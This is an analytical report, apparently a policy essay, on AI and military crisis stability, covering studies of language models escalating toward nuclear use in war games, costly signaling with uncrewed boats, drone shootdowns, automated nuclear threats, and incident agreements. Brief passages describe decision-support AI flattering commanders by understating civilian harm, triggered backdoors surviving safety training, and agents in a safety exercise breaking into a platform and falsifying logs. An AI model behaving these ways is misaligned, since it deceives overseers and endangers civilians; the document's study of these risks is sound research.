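A simpler explanation is that the rules penalized concessions. The side that chose the less escalatory action lost territory, so against the same opposing move, conceding always left a player worse off than standing still, and players couldn't trade a concession for a ceasefire. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would cause allies to defect or rivals to attack elsewhere. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a personal newsletter, likewise argues that the models were just following the rules of a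 zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, since a losing model could have surrendered to prevent a nuclear war and none did. But surrender meant defeat, and the scoring didn't count lives saved.

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. Whether the threats had any effect depends on how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. If they did so only 10% of the time, for example, the threats worked fairly well.

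### Asking once, asking five times and changing the prompt

The first influential experiments of this kind date from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the worst. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive. The models in both studies are several generations old, so the studies are useful mainly for their methods.

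Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models separate questions instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

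Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of recommendations were nuclear, but almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, reached 450 in every deadline game but almost never recommended a nuclear strike when it answered single questions. Those questions involved no territory to lose and no opponent who had just escalated. A headquarters that tested a model only with single questions could therefore badly misjudge how the model would behave in a long exchange.

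The benchmark also shows that one answer is a poor guide to what a model will recommend when asked again. All five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Such variation could affect Payne's results too, since GPT-5.2 might have chosen differently if turn 19 had been replayed. A consistent model isn't necessarily a restrained one, as Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

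Changing the country's name from the United States to North Korea raised the share of nuclear recommendations from 10% to 31%, averaged across the models. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries do have different nuclear doctrines. But a staff that uses a model to predict North Korea's next move should know that the name alone can make a nuclear answer more likely.

Wording mattered less. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but did not significantly change it for five of the eight models. The small increase for GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that in Payne's deadline games, the deadline and the scoring mattered more than the alarming language.

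Elbaum and Panter show that users can also make a model escalate less. They repeated part of the Rivera experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Their changes included lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | |
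| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

They conclude from this that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result does show that a model's behavior under a bare prompt is a poor guide to how a carefully set-up system will behave. However, if a sentence or two can cut escalation by more than half, a careless or hostile sentence might raise it as much, and an outsider can't see a rival's prompt. The score also measured only escalation, so a model that gave up every national goal would have scored very well. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but from only about six in ten runs.

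### What carries over to a real crisis

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that games between models provide data about models, not about people. They argue that war games exist to study human judgement, and no human took part in these. They also expect models to escalate because the available texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from those discussions.

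Their objection counts against Payne's broader claims about theories of deterrence, which concern human leaders. It counts much less against using the study to learn how models behave, a use they accept themselves. A commander whose rival takes advice from a language model wants to know how that model behaves. Their explanation based on the training texts is plausible, but it can't explain why models that probably learned from many of the same books behave differently.

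Role-play also shaped the results. The brief for Beta's leader described him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so a model that praised its own unpredictability while playing him was partly following the brief. But the role doesn't fully explain such statements. All three models played both leaders, yet Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

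The game's rules are less realistic than its roles. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose 1,000 on the same turn, so a side could win if it alone attacked the other's cities, which no real government could count on. Real governments can also usually hear a warning before they have to respond to it, but each player learned of a signal only after the action it described.

The three models Payne tested matter less as newer versions come out. Claude Sonnet 4 was already out of date when he published, as *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out, and he expected all three to be replaced soon. Jensen and colleagues tested its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never recommended nuclear use, but they didn't replicate Payne's study because they used a different test as well as a different version. A proper replication would run Payne's published code on current models and play each scenario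 many times.

In none of these experiments did officers, diplomats or lawyers review the model's choices before they took effect. In a real headquarters, a model's recommendation of 725 would go to people who could reject it, ask again or telephone the other side. They could also make things worse, for instance by telling the model that time was running out. Researchers could test the effect of human involvement by giving human teams the same crisis, half of them with a model's advice, and comparing how often the two groups did what they had announced.

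## Can a rival's autonomous systems be read as signals?

In his simulated crises, Payne could compare each language model's move with its announcement. A frigate captain who sees an uncrewed boat turn towards the ship has only that movement to interpret. Crews have interpreted one another's movements for centuries, and Cold War theorists worked out when such interpretations should be believed. That depends largely on what the people who order a movement give up or risk by doing so, and uncrewed vehicles change what they give up or risk.

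### Why words are cheap

A government will say it would fight for an island whether or not it is bluffing, because it gets the island if the other side gives way. The other side knows this and discounts the threat, even when it is real. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that war may follow when a government can't make a true warning believable.

The economist Thomas Schelling described nuclear crises as contests in risk-taking. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to avoid an accident.

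The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from what he called indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals in his sense have an agreed meaning, and a liar can send them as easily as an honest government. Indices are evidence that observers believe because they think the sender can't easily fake it, such as the number of warships in a harbour.

The political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly, which *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) applies to new weapons. A government sinks costs when it spends money it won't get back whatever happens next, as when it moves an army to a border. It ties its hands when it spends nothing now but would suffer heavily for backing down, as when a leader who must later face voters makes a public threat. A small "tripwire" force on an ally's border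 does both. It costs money and can't stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would make it very hard for their government to stay out of the war.

Suppose that a bluffing government values an island at 10 and a resolute one values it at 60, in any unit. War would cost either of them 20, and each has an even chance of winning. Sterbenz and Trager's condition for being willing to fight is

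p × v − c > 0

where p is the chance of winning, v the value of the prize and c the cost of war. The bluffer's result is 5 − 20 = −15, so it would not fight. The resolute government's is 30 − 20 = 10, so it would. If sending a crewed fleet costs 12, the bluffer stays at home, because even a successful threat would cost more than the island is worth to it. The resolute government sends the fleet, and its rival can tell the two apart. A swarm of uncrewed boats that costs only 1 to send tells the rival nothing, because both governments would send it.

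The result changes if drones also lower the cost of war itself, as they might against an opponent too weak to hit back. If that cost falls from 20 to 2, a state that was bluffing before would now gain by fighting (5 − 2 = 3). Its threat is then genuine and the rival should believe it, even though the boats cost almost nothing to send. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect cheap autonomous weapons to make credible threats against weak states. Against a state that can damage the sender's cities, war stays costly however cheap the boats are, so the sender must still risk lives or large sums to be believed. Their analysis assumes that only one side has autonomous weapons, which is true in fewer and fewer disputes.

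### Promises about software

Governments also send signals about how they will use AI, often to reassure rather than threaten. *Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) describes four ways to make such signals costly.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | On breaking a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large testing facilities |
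| Instalment costs | Over the following years | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can recover some later | AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Suppose a navy announces that a person must approve every shot its uncrewed boats fire. The promise binds the navy only if somebody would notice a violation, but a shot looks the same from outside with or without approval. Regular inspections of the boats' logs would be more convincing, but a rival might also learn from them how to defeat the software. CSET recognises this tension between transparency and security.

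Building software that people can interpret is weak evidence that a navy has peaceful aims, because the navy has its own reasons to want such software. It is better evidence that the navy's officers will know what their boats are doing, which may matter just as much to a nervous neighbour. CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs of signals differently from how governments do. A manufacturer's sales video of a boat ramming a ship could look like a statement of national policy.

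### What an uncrewed boat doesn't reveal

A crewed warship that approaches a rival's frigate makes a believable threat because it puts its own sailors at risk, and its captain can answer a radio call. An uncrewed boat has no one aboard to be put at risk or to answer the radio. Someone ashore may be able to answer for it, if the frigate's captain can find out whom to call and the data link works.

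If software chose an uncrewed boat's manoeuvre near a frigate, the human decision came earlier, when somebody launched the boat with a particular set of rules. That person may have done so days before, without this frigate in mind. The manoeuvre can then be good evidence of the rules while revealing little about what the rival government wants now. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* points out that President Kennedy's main question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, not what missiles it had on the island. The essay adds that people are prone to see intentions where there are none.

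An observer has to determine whether anyone ordered the manoeuvre and whether the boat performed as its designers intended, which gives four possible combinations.

| Combination | What happened | What the frigate might see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, performed as designed | An officer told the boat to block the frigate | Other vessels move at the same time, and the owner defends the act |
| Ordered, not performed as designed | An officer ordered a close pass, but a steering fault made it a collision course | A steady approach, then a sudden move that also endangers the boat |
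| Not ordered, performed as designed | A rule to keep other craft 500 metres from a pier applied | The same turn whenever any vessel comes within that distance |
| Not ordered, not performed as designed | A sensor failed, or somebody jammed it | Erratic movement, and perhaps a warning from the owner |

None of these signs is conclusive. The owner can order the boat to block the frigate and claim a fault afterwards. If the boat really did fail, the owner may still defend the manoeuvre to avoid looking incompetent. Even the owner may not know which happened until engineers have read the logs.

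In the third combination, nobody ordered the turn, but somebody wrote the 500-metre rule behind it and can keep or change that rule. This case is the easiest to misjudge because the turn can look like an accident. The boat's behaviour is an index of the rule, in Jervis's sense, and may be more reliable evidence of it than a crew's behaviour would be, because crews get tired, angry or frightened.

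Repeated encounters help with one of the two questions, whether there is a fault. Suppose the captain starts with probabilities of 20%, 5%, 60% and 15% for the four combinations, in the table's order. The boat then makes the same turn on three approaches. If three identical turns would occur 50%, 10%, 90% and 5% of the time under those combinations, the captain's probabilities become about 15%, 1%, 83% and 1% by Bayes' theorem. The chance of a fault of either kind falls from 20% to 2%, but there is still a 16% chance that somebody ordered the turns.

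To tell whether the boat is following a new order or an existing rule, the captain needs a case in which its behaviour changed but its surroundings did not. If the boat ignored ships at 400 metres all week, then blocked one the morning after a diplomatic quarrel, somebody probably gave a new order or changed a setting. The frigate's crew can look for such a change by watching from a distance how the boat treats fishing vessels and ferries, instead of making three risky approaches.

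### Two American aircraft without crews

People on the ground controlled both aircraft in the following encounters, so the cases can show how the absence of a crew affected a government's response, but not how governments respond to manoeuvres chosen by software.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone that had cost $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the loss did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump gave the same reason, stressing that nobody had been in the drone and saying that a crew would have made "a big, big difference" (quoted in Lin-Greenberg, *Wargame of Drones*, 2022).

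By his own account, Trump called off airstrikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He considered this out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also doubted that Iran's leaders had ordered the shot, even though people had fired the missile. He had told reporters that he suspected an Iranian officer of making a mistake.

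An Iranian commander claimed afterwards that a crewed American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that his forces had chosen not to shoot at it. If that is true, Iran's choice of target signaled that it would use force but did not want to kill Americans. Iran could not have sent that message by shooting down a crewed aircraft.

The second encounter took place over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. According to US European Command, two Russian Su-27 fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone and one struck the drone's propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. The Pentagon released video from the drone's camera, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador. American surveillance flights continued.

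General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said that the aggressive interception was intentional but that he did not yet know whether the collision was. He was choosing between the table's first two combinations, although the intercepting aircraft had a pilot. Having a crew aboard makes it easier to rule out a sensor fault but doesn't reveal what the crew's superiors ordered.

The MQ-9 case is weaker evidence than the Global Hawk case that the United States responded mildly because no crew was aboard. Washington would have had strong reasons to avoid fighting a nuclear power even if the aircraft had been crewed. The loss of a crewed aircraft does not always lead to strikes either. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States assembled a large force, but President Nixon did not attack.

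Lin-Greenberg offers a closer comparison from 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Both incidents involved the same countries and the same war, though the second might have provoked more anger than the first even if the jet had been uncrewed.

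### War games with a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg also ran war games in which only the type of aircraft differed. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air headquarters. An imaginary country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that it was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

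None of the four drone teams proposed airstrikes, while all three other teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, this split would occur by chance one time in 35. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they still worried about looking weak, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

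Since the crew died in every game with a crewed plane, the games can't separate the effect of having people aboard from the effect of their deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 US military officers by adding versions in which the pilot was rescued or captured. On a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike, officers chose stronger responses for the crewed aircraft than for the drone even when the pilot survived.

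These results are about losing one's own drone, so a captain interpreting a rival's drone can use them only indirectly, by expecting the rival to react mildly if the frigate shoots it down. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his games were more willing to shoot at drones. That makes a drone a poor tripwire, since a tripwire works by ensuring that an attack has serious consequences for the attacker.

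A war game at the research organisation RAND supports this. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), led by Yuna Huh Wong, concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look to an ally like a weaker commitment. Both can be true if an ally cares mainly about whether help will come, while an enemy also considers whom it would have to kill.

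### When the machine does the harm

Losing a machine seems to make people less angry, but a rival's machine that kills someone may make them angrier. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used survey experiments with American national security practitioners to study decisions in a crisis. It found that the use of AI by either side significantly affected those decisions, according to the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*.

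Just Security describes research in which experts were more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as an accidental shootdown. The main motive for retaliation may have been to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. Just Security does not give the size of the difference, so a commander can learn only its direction.

The reaction makes some sense, because a government that sends out a weapon with authority to fire has accepted the risk of a fault, whereas a sailor's panic is harder to foresee. But many governments may expect the opposite, hoping that a rival will excuse a malfunction because nobody meant any harm. Offering that explanation could then make matters worse. They would also have a reason to blame a human operator for what the software did, which would mislead anyone trying to work out which of the four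 combinations had occurred.

Giving a machine authority to decide can also make people cautious. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School describes two large simulations in which a researcher, Whyte, gave military and policy professionals no AI, AI as an aid, or AI with authority to decide. Participants behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis when AI was an aid, but when it had authority they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. Hesitation leaves time to ask a rival what happened, though it could be dangerous if an attack really is under way.

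In the experiments on losses and accidents, the harm had already happened, but the frigate's captain has to interpret the boat's turn before any harm is done. A useful experiment would show officers the same threatening manoeuvre by a crewed boat, a remotely controlled one and an autonomous one, and ask each time what they thought the owner intended and whether they would fire.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

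Automation might also make a threat more credible. Schelling compared brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and wins if the other driver sees it. Handing a decision to a machine could commit a government to its threat in the same way, since software takes retaliation into account only if somebody has programmed it to.

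The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. They all read a vague warning from President Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected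 the NATO attack. Members of the public saw one version, while the MPs saw both in random order.

In the first public sample, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56% thought so for the explicit threats. Automation raised the average estimate of its likelihood by another 12 percentage points. With automation, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 11% without it. The second sample read milder wording, which omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

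| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Effectiveness of the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The MPs thought a nuclear attack was about as likely whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

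A threat gives its target a reason to obey only if obeying makes the target safer. In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO defied Russia, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 13 points if NATO obeyed. Automation therefore did not increase the benefit of obeying. Among the MPs, the gap between the two risks was 12.2 points without automation and 10.9 with it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident may still push a target to back down. Backing down for that reason would make sense if it ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off, but not if Russia left it on.

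But explicit threats also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague warning did. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, which they call incredibly dangerous.

Their scenario also removed a difficulty that a real government would face, because participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automatic system was on. Normally a rival can't see a software setting, and a hidden override would let humans take back control. Players in RAND's game put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve, which works only if the other side learns of the setting and believes that it will stay in place. An announcement alone isn't enough, since a government could make one whether or not it was true. A government could prove the setting by letting a rival inspect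 the code, but the rival might then find a way to disable the system.

### More incidents and less time

The argument that automation makes crises more dangerous rests largely on speed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear of "flash wars", which automated systems would escalate before people could intervene. In RAND's game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Two systems that each take one second to respond to the other's last move can make 600 moves between them in the ten minutes it might take to reach a rival headquarters by telephone.

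*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a slower version of the problem. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether the exercises were a political message, coercion or preparation for war. AI can detect such movements sooner, but it doesn't explain them any better. If a government responds to the early warning by moving its own ships, the other side has to interpret that move, and each may end up reacting to the other's precautions. RSIS therefore suggests asking whether a response is visible and whether it can be reversed. For example, the other side would see a second frigate at once, but it wouldn't see a repeat check of a radar track, which is also easy to reverse.

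Better early warning from AI could, however, give leaders more time to think and fewer false alarms. Michael Horowitz, in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), writes that it is by far the minority view that AI could strengthen stability. He also rejects universal claims about AI's effect on stability, since the effect depends on how mature the technology is and what each side has.

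The better-supported argument for stability is based on drones. Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. He writes of "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. States can send, threaten and shoot down machines in disputes where they would once have had to risk lives or do nothing.

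Drones make a large war less likely only if they reduce the chance that each incident escalates by a larger factor than they increase the number of incidents. Suppose that crewed aircraft are involved in ten incidents a year, each with a 2% chance of escalating, for an average of 0.2 escalations a year. If drones raise the number of incidents to 40 and lower the chance to 0.4%, the average falls to 0.16. If the chance falls only to 1%, the average rises to 0.4. Lin-Greenberg's seven games about Katunia can't show which outcome is more likely, because each began after a shootdown and so didn't measure how many shootdowns there would be. He also accepts that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

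The evidence favours the optimists for unarmed, remotely controlled aircraft, whose loss kills nobody and leaves time to think. Washington had about a day to decide how to respond to the loss of the Global Hawk. The pessimists have the stronger case for armed systems that can fire by themselves near crewed ships, although much of the evidence comes from one war game and from surveys. Two armed boats instructed to return fire could sink each other before either navy asked whether anyone had ordered the first shot.

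## Which staff practices and agreements between states would reduce misreading?

A navy has to find out why its own boat fired before it can explain the reason to another navy. The officers who launched the boat may not know which rule applied, and the engineers who wrote the rule may never have heard of the frigate, so the navy needs someone who understands both groups.

### Integrators

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term "integrators" for people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, tell its developers what users need and teach users what its outputs mean. Developers often know little about military affairs, and senior users often have no technical training. The article deals with decisions to go to war, but a targeting staff has the same problem. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the system's design or the user and overlook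 the work of fitting the system to its users.

Japanese naval codes failed in 1942 partly because of how people used them. American codebreakers suspected that the codeword AF meant Midway, so they broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then reported in code that AF was short of water, which confirmed the target of their planned attack. Müller and colleagues think better training would have led the users to vary their codewords. A code has clearly failed when the enemy reads a message and acts on it, but bad advice to start a war may never come to light, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An integrator therefore has to look for errors rather than wait for complaints.

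An integrator for a targeting staff would need to know which version of the model is running, what data it learned from, which databases it can't reach and what changed in the last update. The integrator would also need to know what users take a score of 0.87 to mean, how long they look at it and what they do when the system fails. Manuals rarely cover such things, so an integrator learns them by watching people work. In 2003, for example, users of American planning software kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer method the tool offered. An integrator aboard the Gettysburg, where the identification systems reportedly failed several times a day, might have asked how the next watch would find out about a failure.

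This knowledge is of little use if senior officers can ignore it. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who are outside consultants, and that people in a weak position tend to keep quiet. They want armed forces to treat the integrator's job as safety-critical, with compulsory training and required discussions with users. They leave open how far integrators should be able to change a decision.

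To stop an action, an integrator would need a written trigger, such as a failed data feed or a target file older than a set date, because a colonel would dismiss a general feeling of unease. The integrator would also need direct access to the commander and a boss other than the officer who wants to strike. The integrator's authority should depend on the time available. If the target is a building that will still be there in an hour, the integrator could hold the strike until someone has rechecked the sources. If a missile may be a minute away, a hold could kill the crew, so the integrator should only announce that a feed has failed and leave the decision to the captain. A commander should be able to override any hold, provided the override is logged under the commander's name.

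### Testing officers and software together

Pfaff argues that a force should judge how well its people and machines work together as a team, which a test of the software alone can't establish. Suppose, for example, that software makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them sound. Officers reject five of the ten unsound ones, but also nine sound ones. They get 86 right, fewer than the 90 they would have got right by accepting everything.

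The supplier then delivers a new version with 94 sound recommendations. Its six errors are harder to notice, and the officers catch only one of them. If they still reject nine sound recommendations, they again judge 86 correctly and accept five unsound ones. A test of the software alone would show a clear improvement, but the headquarters would make as many mistakes as before. This doesn't by itself justify removing the officers' review, since one unsound strike that they stop may matter more than several sound ones that they delay.

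Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, a headquarters would have to repeat such a test often. The headquarters could keep several hundred old cases with known answers and give each officer 60 of them whenever the model changes. At two minutes a case, that takes two hours. The set has to include cases that the software gets wrong. Officers also have to get cases they haven't seen before, or the test will measure their memory.

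A team test can also expose flattery. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a system may tell operators what they want to hear, such as by playing down the expected harm to civilians when a high estimate would complicate the mission. As with the convoy requests, testers can change what they tell the system about the commander's wishes and keep everything else the same. They are much less likely to catch deliberate tampering. An enemy who gains access to a model might train it to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and testers who don't know the trigger will probably never set it off. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

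### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on lethal autonomy, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive does not cover AI decision-support systems, because they do not fire weapons. Suppose Maven proposes a building as a target, an operator accepts after 20 seconds, and a guided missile hits the building. Under the directive's definitions, the operator selected the target and the missile was at most semi-autonomous, so the software that found the building needed no review under it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this gap as still open in their memo, which mentions the use of such systems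 in Iran. They say it is a mistake to assume that software preserves human judgement whenever a person makes the final decision, because the software has already narrowed the choice.

They propose to extend the directive. One named person in the chain of command would answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The software would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems as a "means or method of warfare".

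In its January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon argues for fast adoption on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect systems. This argument is serious because an enemy who finds targets faster may destroy a force that is still checking its targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves accept that such software can give a decisive advantage.

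The proposal for repeated review is the most vulnerable to this argument. Checking each of 1,000 targets once, for half an hour, would already fill a shift for 63 analysts. Reviews at every stage would add to that, and the later ones would probably become a formality. It would be better to check each target thoroughly once, against its original sources, and again only if something important changes. In the memo's example, a target is about to move, so an analyst asks for new options, and the only bomb within reach has a larger blast radius. That change warrants a second look at the civilians nearby.

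Keeping logs takes commanders almost no time, and the reasons for delay hardly apply to it. A record of the model's inputs and what appeared on the screen is more reliable than the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what determined the answer. An officer held responsible for a bad strike has an incentive to blame the machine, and a log can show whether the screen displayed what the officer claims. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle here than between states, although a contractor may resist handing over records that reveal how its product works.

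Legal review is harder to reconcile with speed. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Müller and colleagues doubt that anyone can give a conclusive answer for software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The forces would also have replaced the model by the end of a six-month review. Lawyers could instead review how a headquarters uses the software, including which decisions it influences and which checks must come first, because that use changes less often than the model.

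### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

A rival can see how ships behave but not these staff procedures. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which they signed in May 1972 after years of harassment between their ships and aircraft. In 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

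Under the agreement, captains follow the international rules against collision and keep out of the other side's formations. They may shadow the other side's ships only from a safe distance, and must not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at them. Ships announce certain manoeuvres with agreed signals. Each government normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping or aircraft. After a collision or near miss, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés. They also meet regularly to review complaints.

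The agreement needs no inspectors, because sailors can see where a gun is pointing. It also reveals little about either navy's plans. It helps when neither side wants a collision, but it can't stop a government that wants one. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States considered open to its ships.

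Uncrewed craft don't fit the agreement's definitions, which require an aircraft to be "manned" and a warship to have a commanding officer and a crew. On a literal reading, the American MQ-9 that came down in the Black Sea in 2023 was not an aircraft. The rules also set no minimum distance for shadowing, so they rely on a captain's judgement. A programmer would have to turn "a safe distance" into metres, and two navies might choose very different numbers.

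### An incident under an agreement for autonomous systems

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement, to reduce accidental escalation and doubt about how far people had intended an autonomous system's actions. The details below are invented, and so is the incident, in which a foreign frigate meets an uncrewed boat guarding a harbour.

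| Step | What happens | What the frigate's navy can check |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Four days ahead, the owner announces that its boats will block any vessel within 500 metres of the pier and will show a special light when software is steering | Whether the boats treat ferries and fishing vessels in the same way |
| Query | The frigate passes 450 metres from the pier and a boat turns across its bow. The frigate transmits a code that asks who or what chose the turn | Whether the boat answers at all |
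| Reply | The boat automatically sends the code for its distance rule. Within three minutes an officer ashore confirms that nobody ordered the turn | Whether the boat breaks off when the frigate moves out to 600 metres |
| Verification | The owner sends a digital fingerprint of the boat's log within the hour and shows ten minutes of the log at a later meeting | Whether the log matches the fingerprint and the frigate's own radar record |

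A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one entry in the log would produce a different fingerprint, so the owner couldn't rewrite the log later without the other navy noticing. If the boat computes a separate fingerprint for every minute of the log, the owner can show ten minutes and keep the rest secret.

The fingerprint can't prove that the log was true to begin with. An officer could have given the order by telephone, or the software could have recorded something false. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A boat would therefore need a separate recorder that its steering software can't edit. The frigate's radar can reveal a false position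 in the log, but not a false reason.

Secrecy also limits the notification. A rival who knows about the 500-metre rule can loiter at 510 metres, or send in a few fishing boats to draw the guards away from the pier. So navies would probably publish their rules for peacetime encounters and keep their wartime settings secret. The frigate's captain could then rely less on the published rule in a crisis, when it is most needed, because the guards might have switched to the secret settings.

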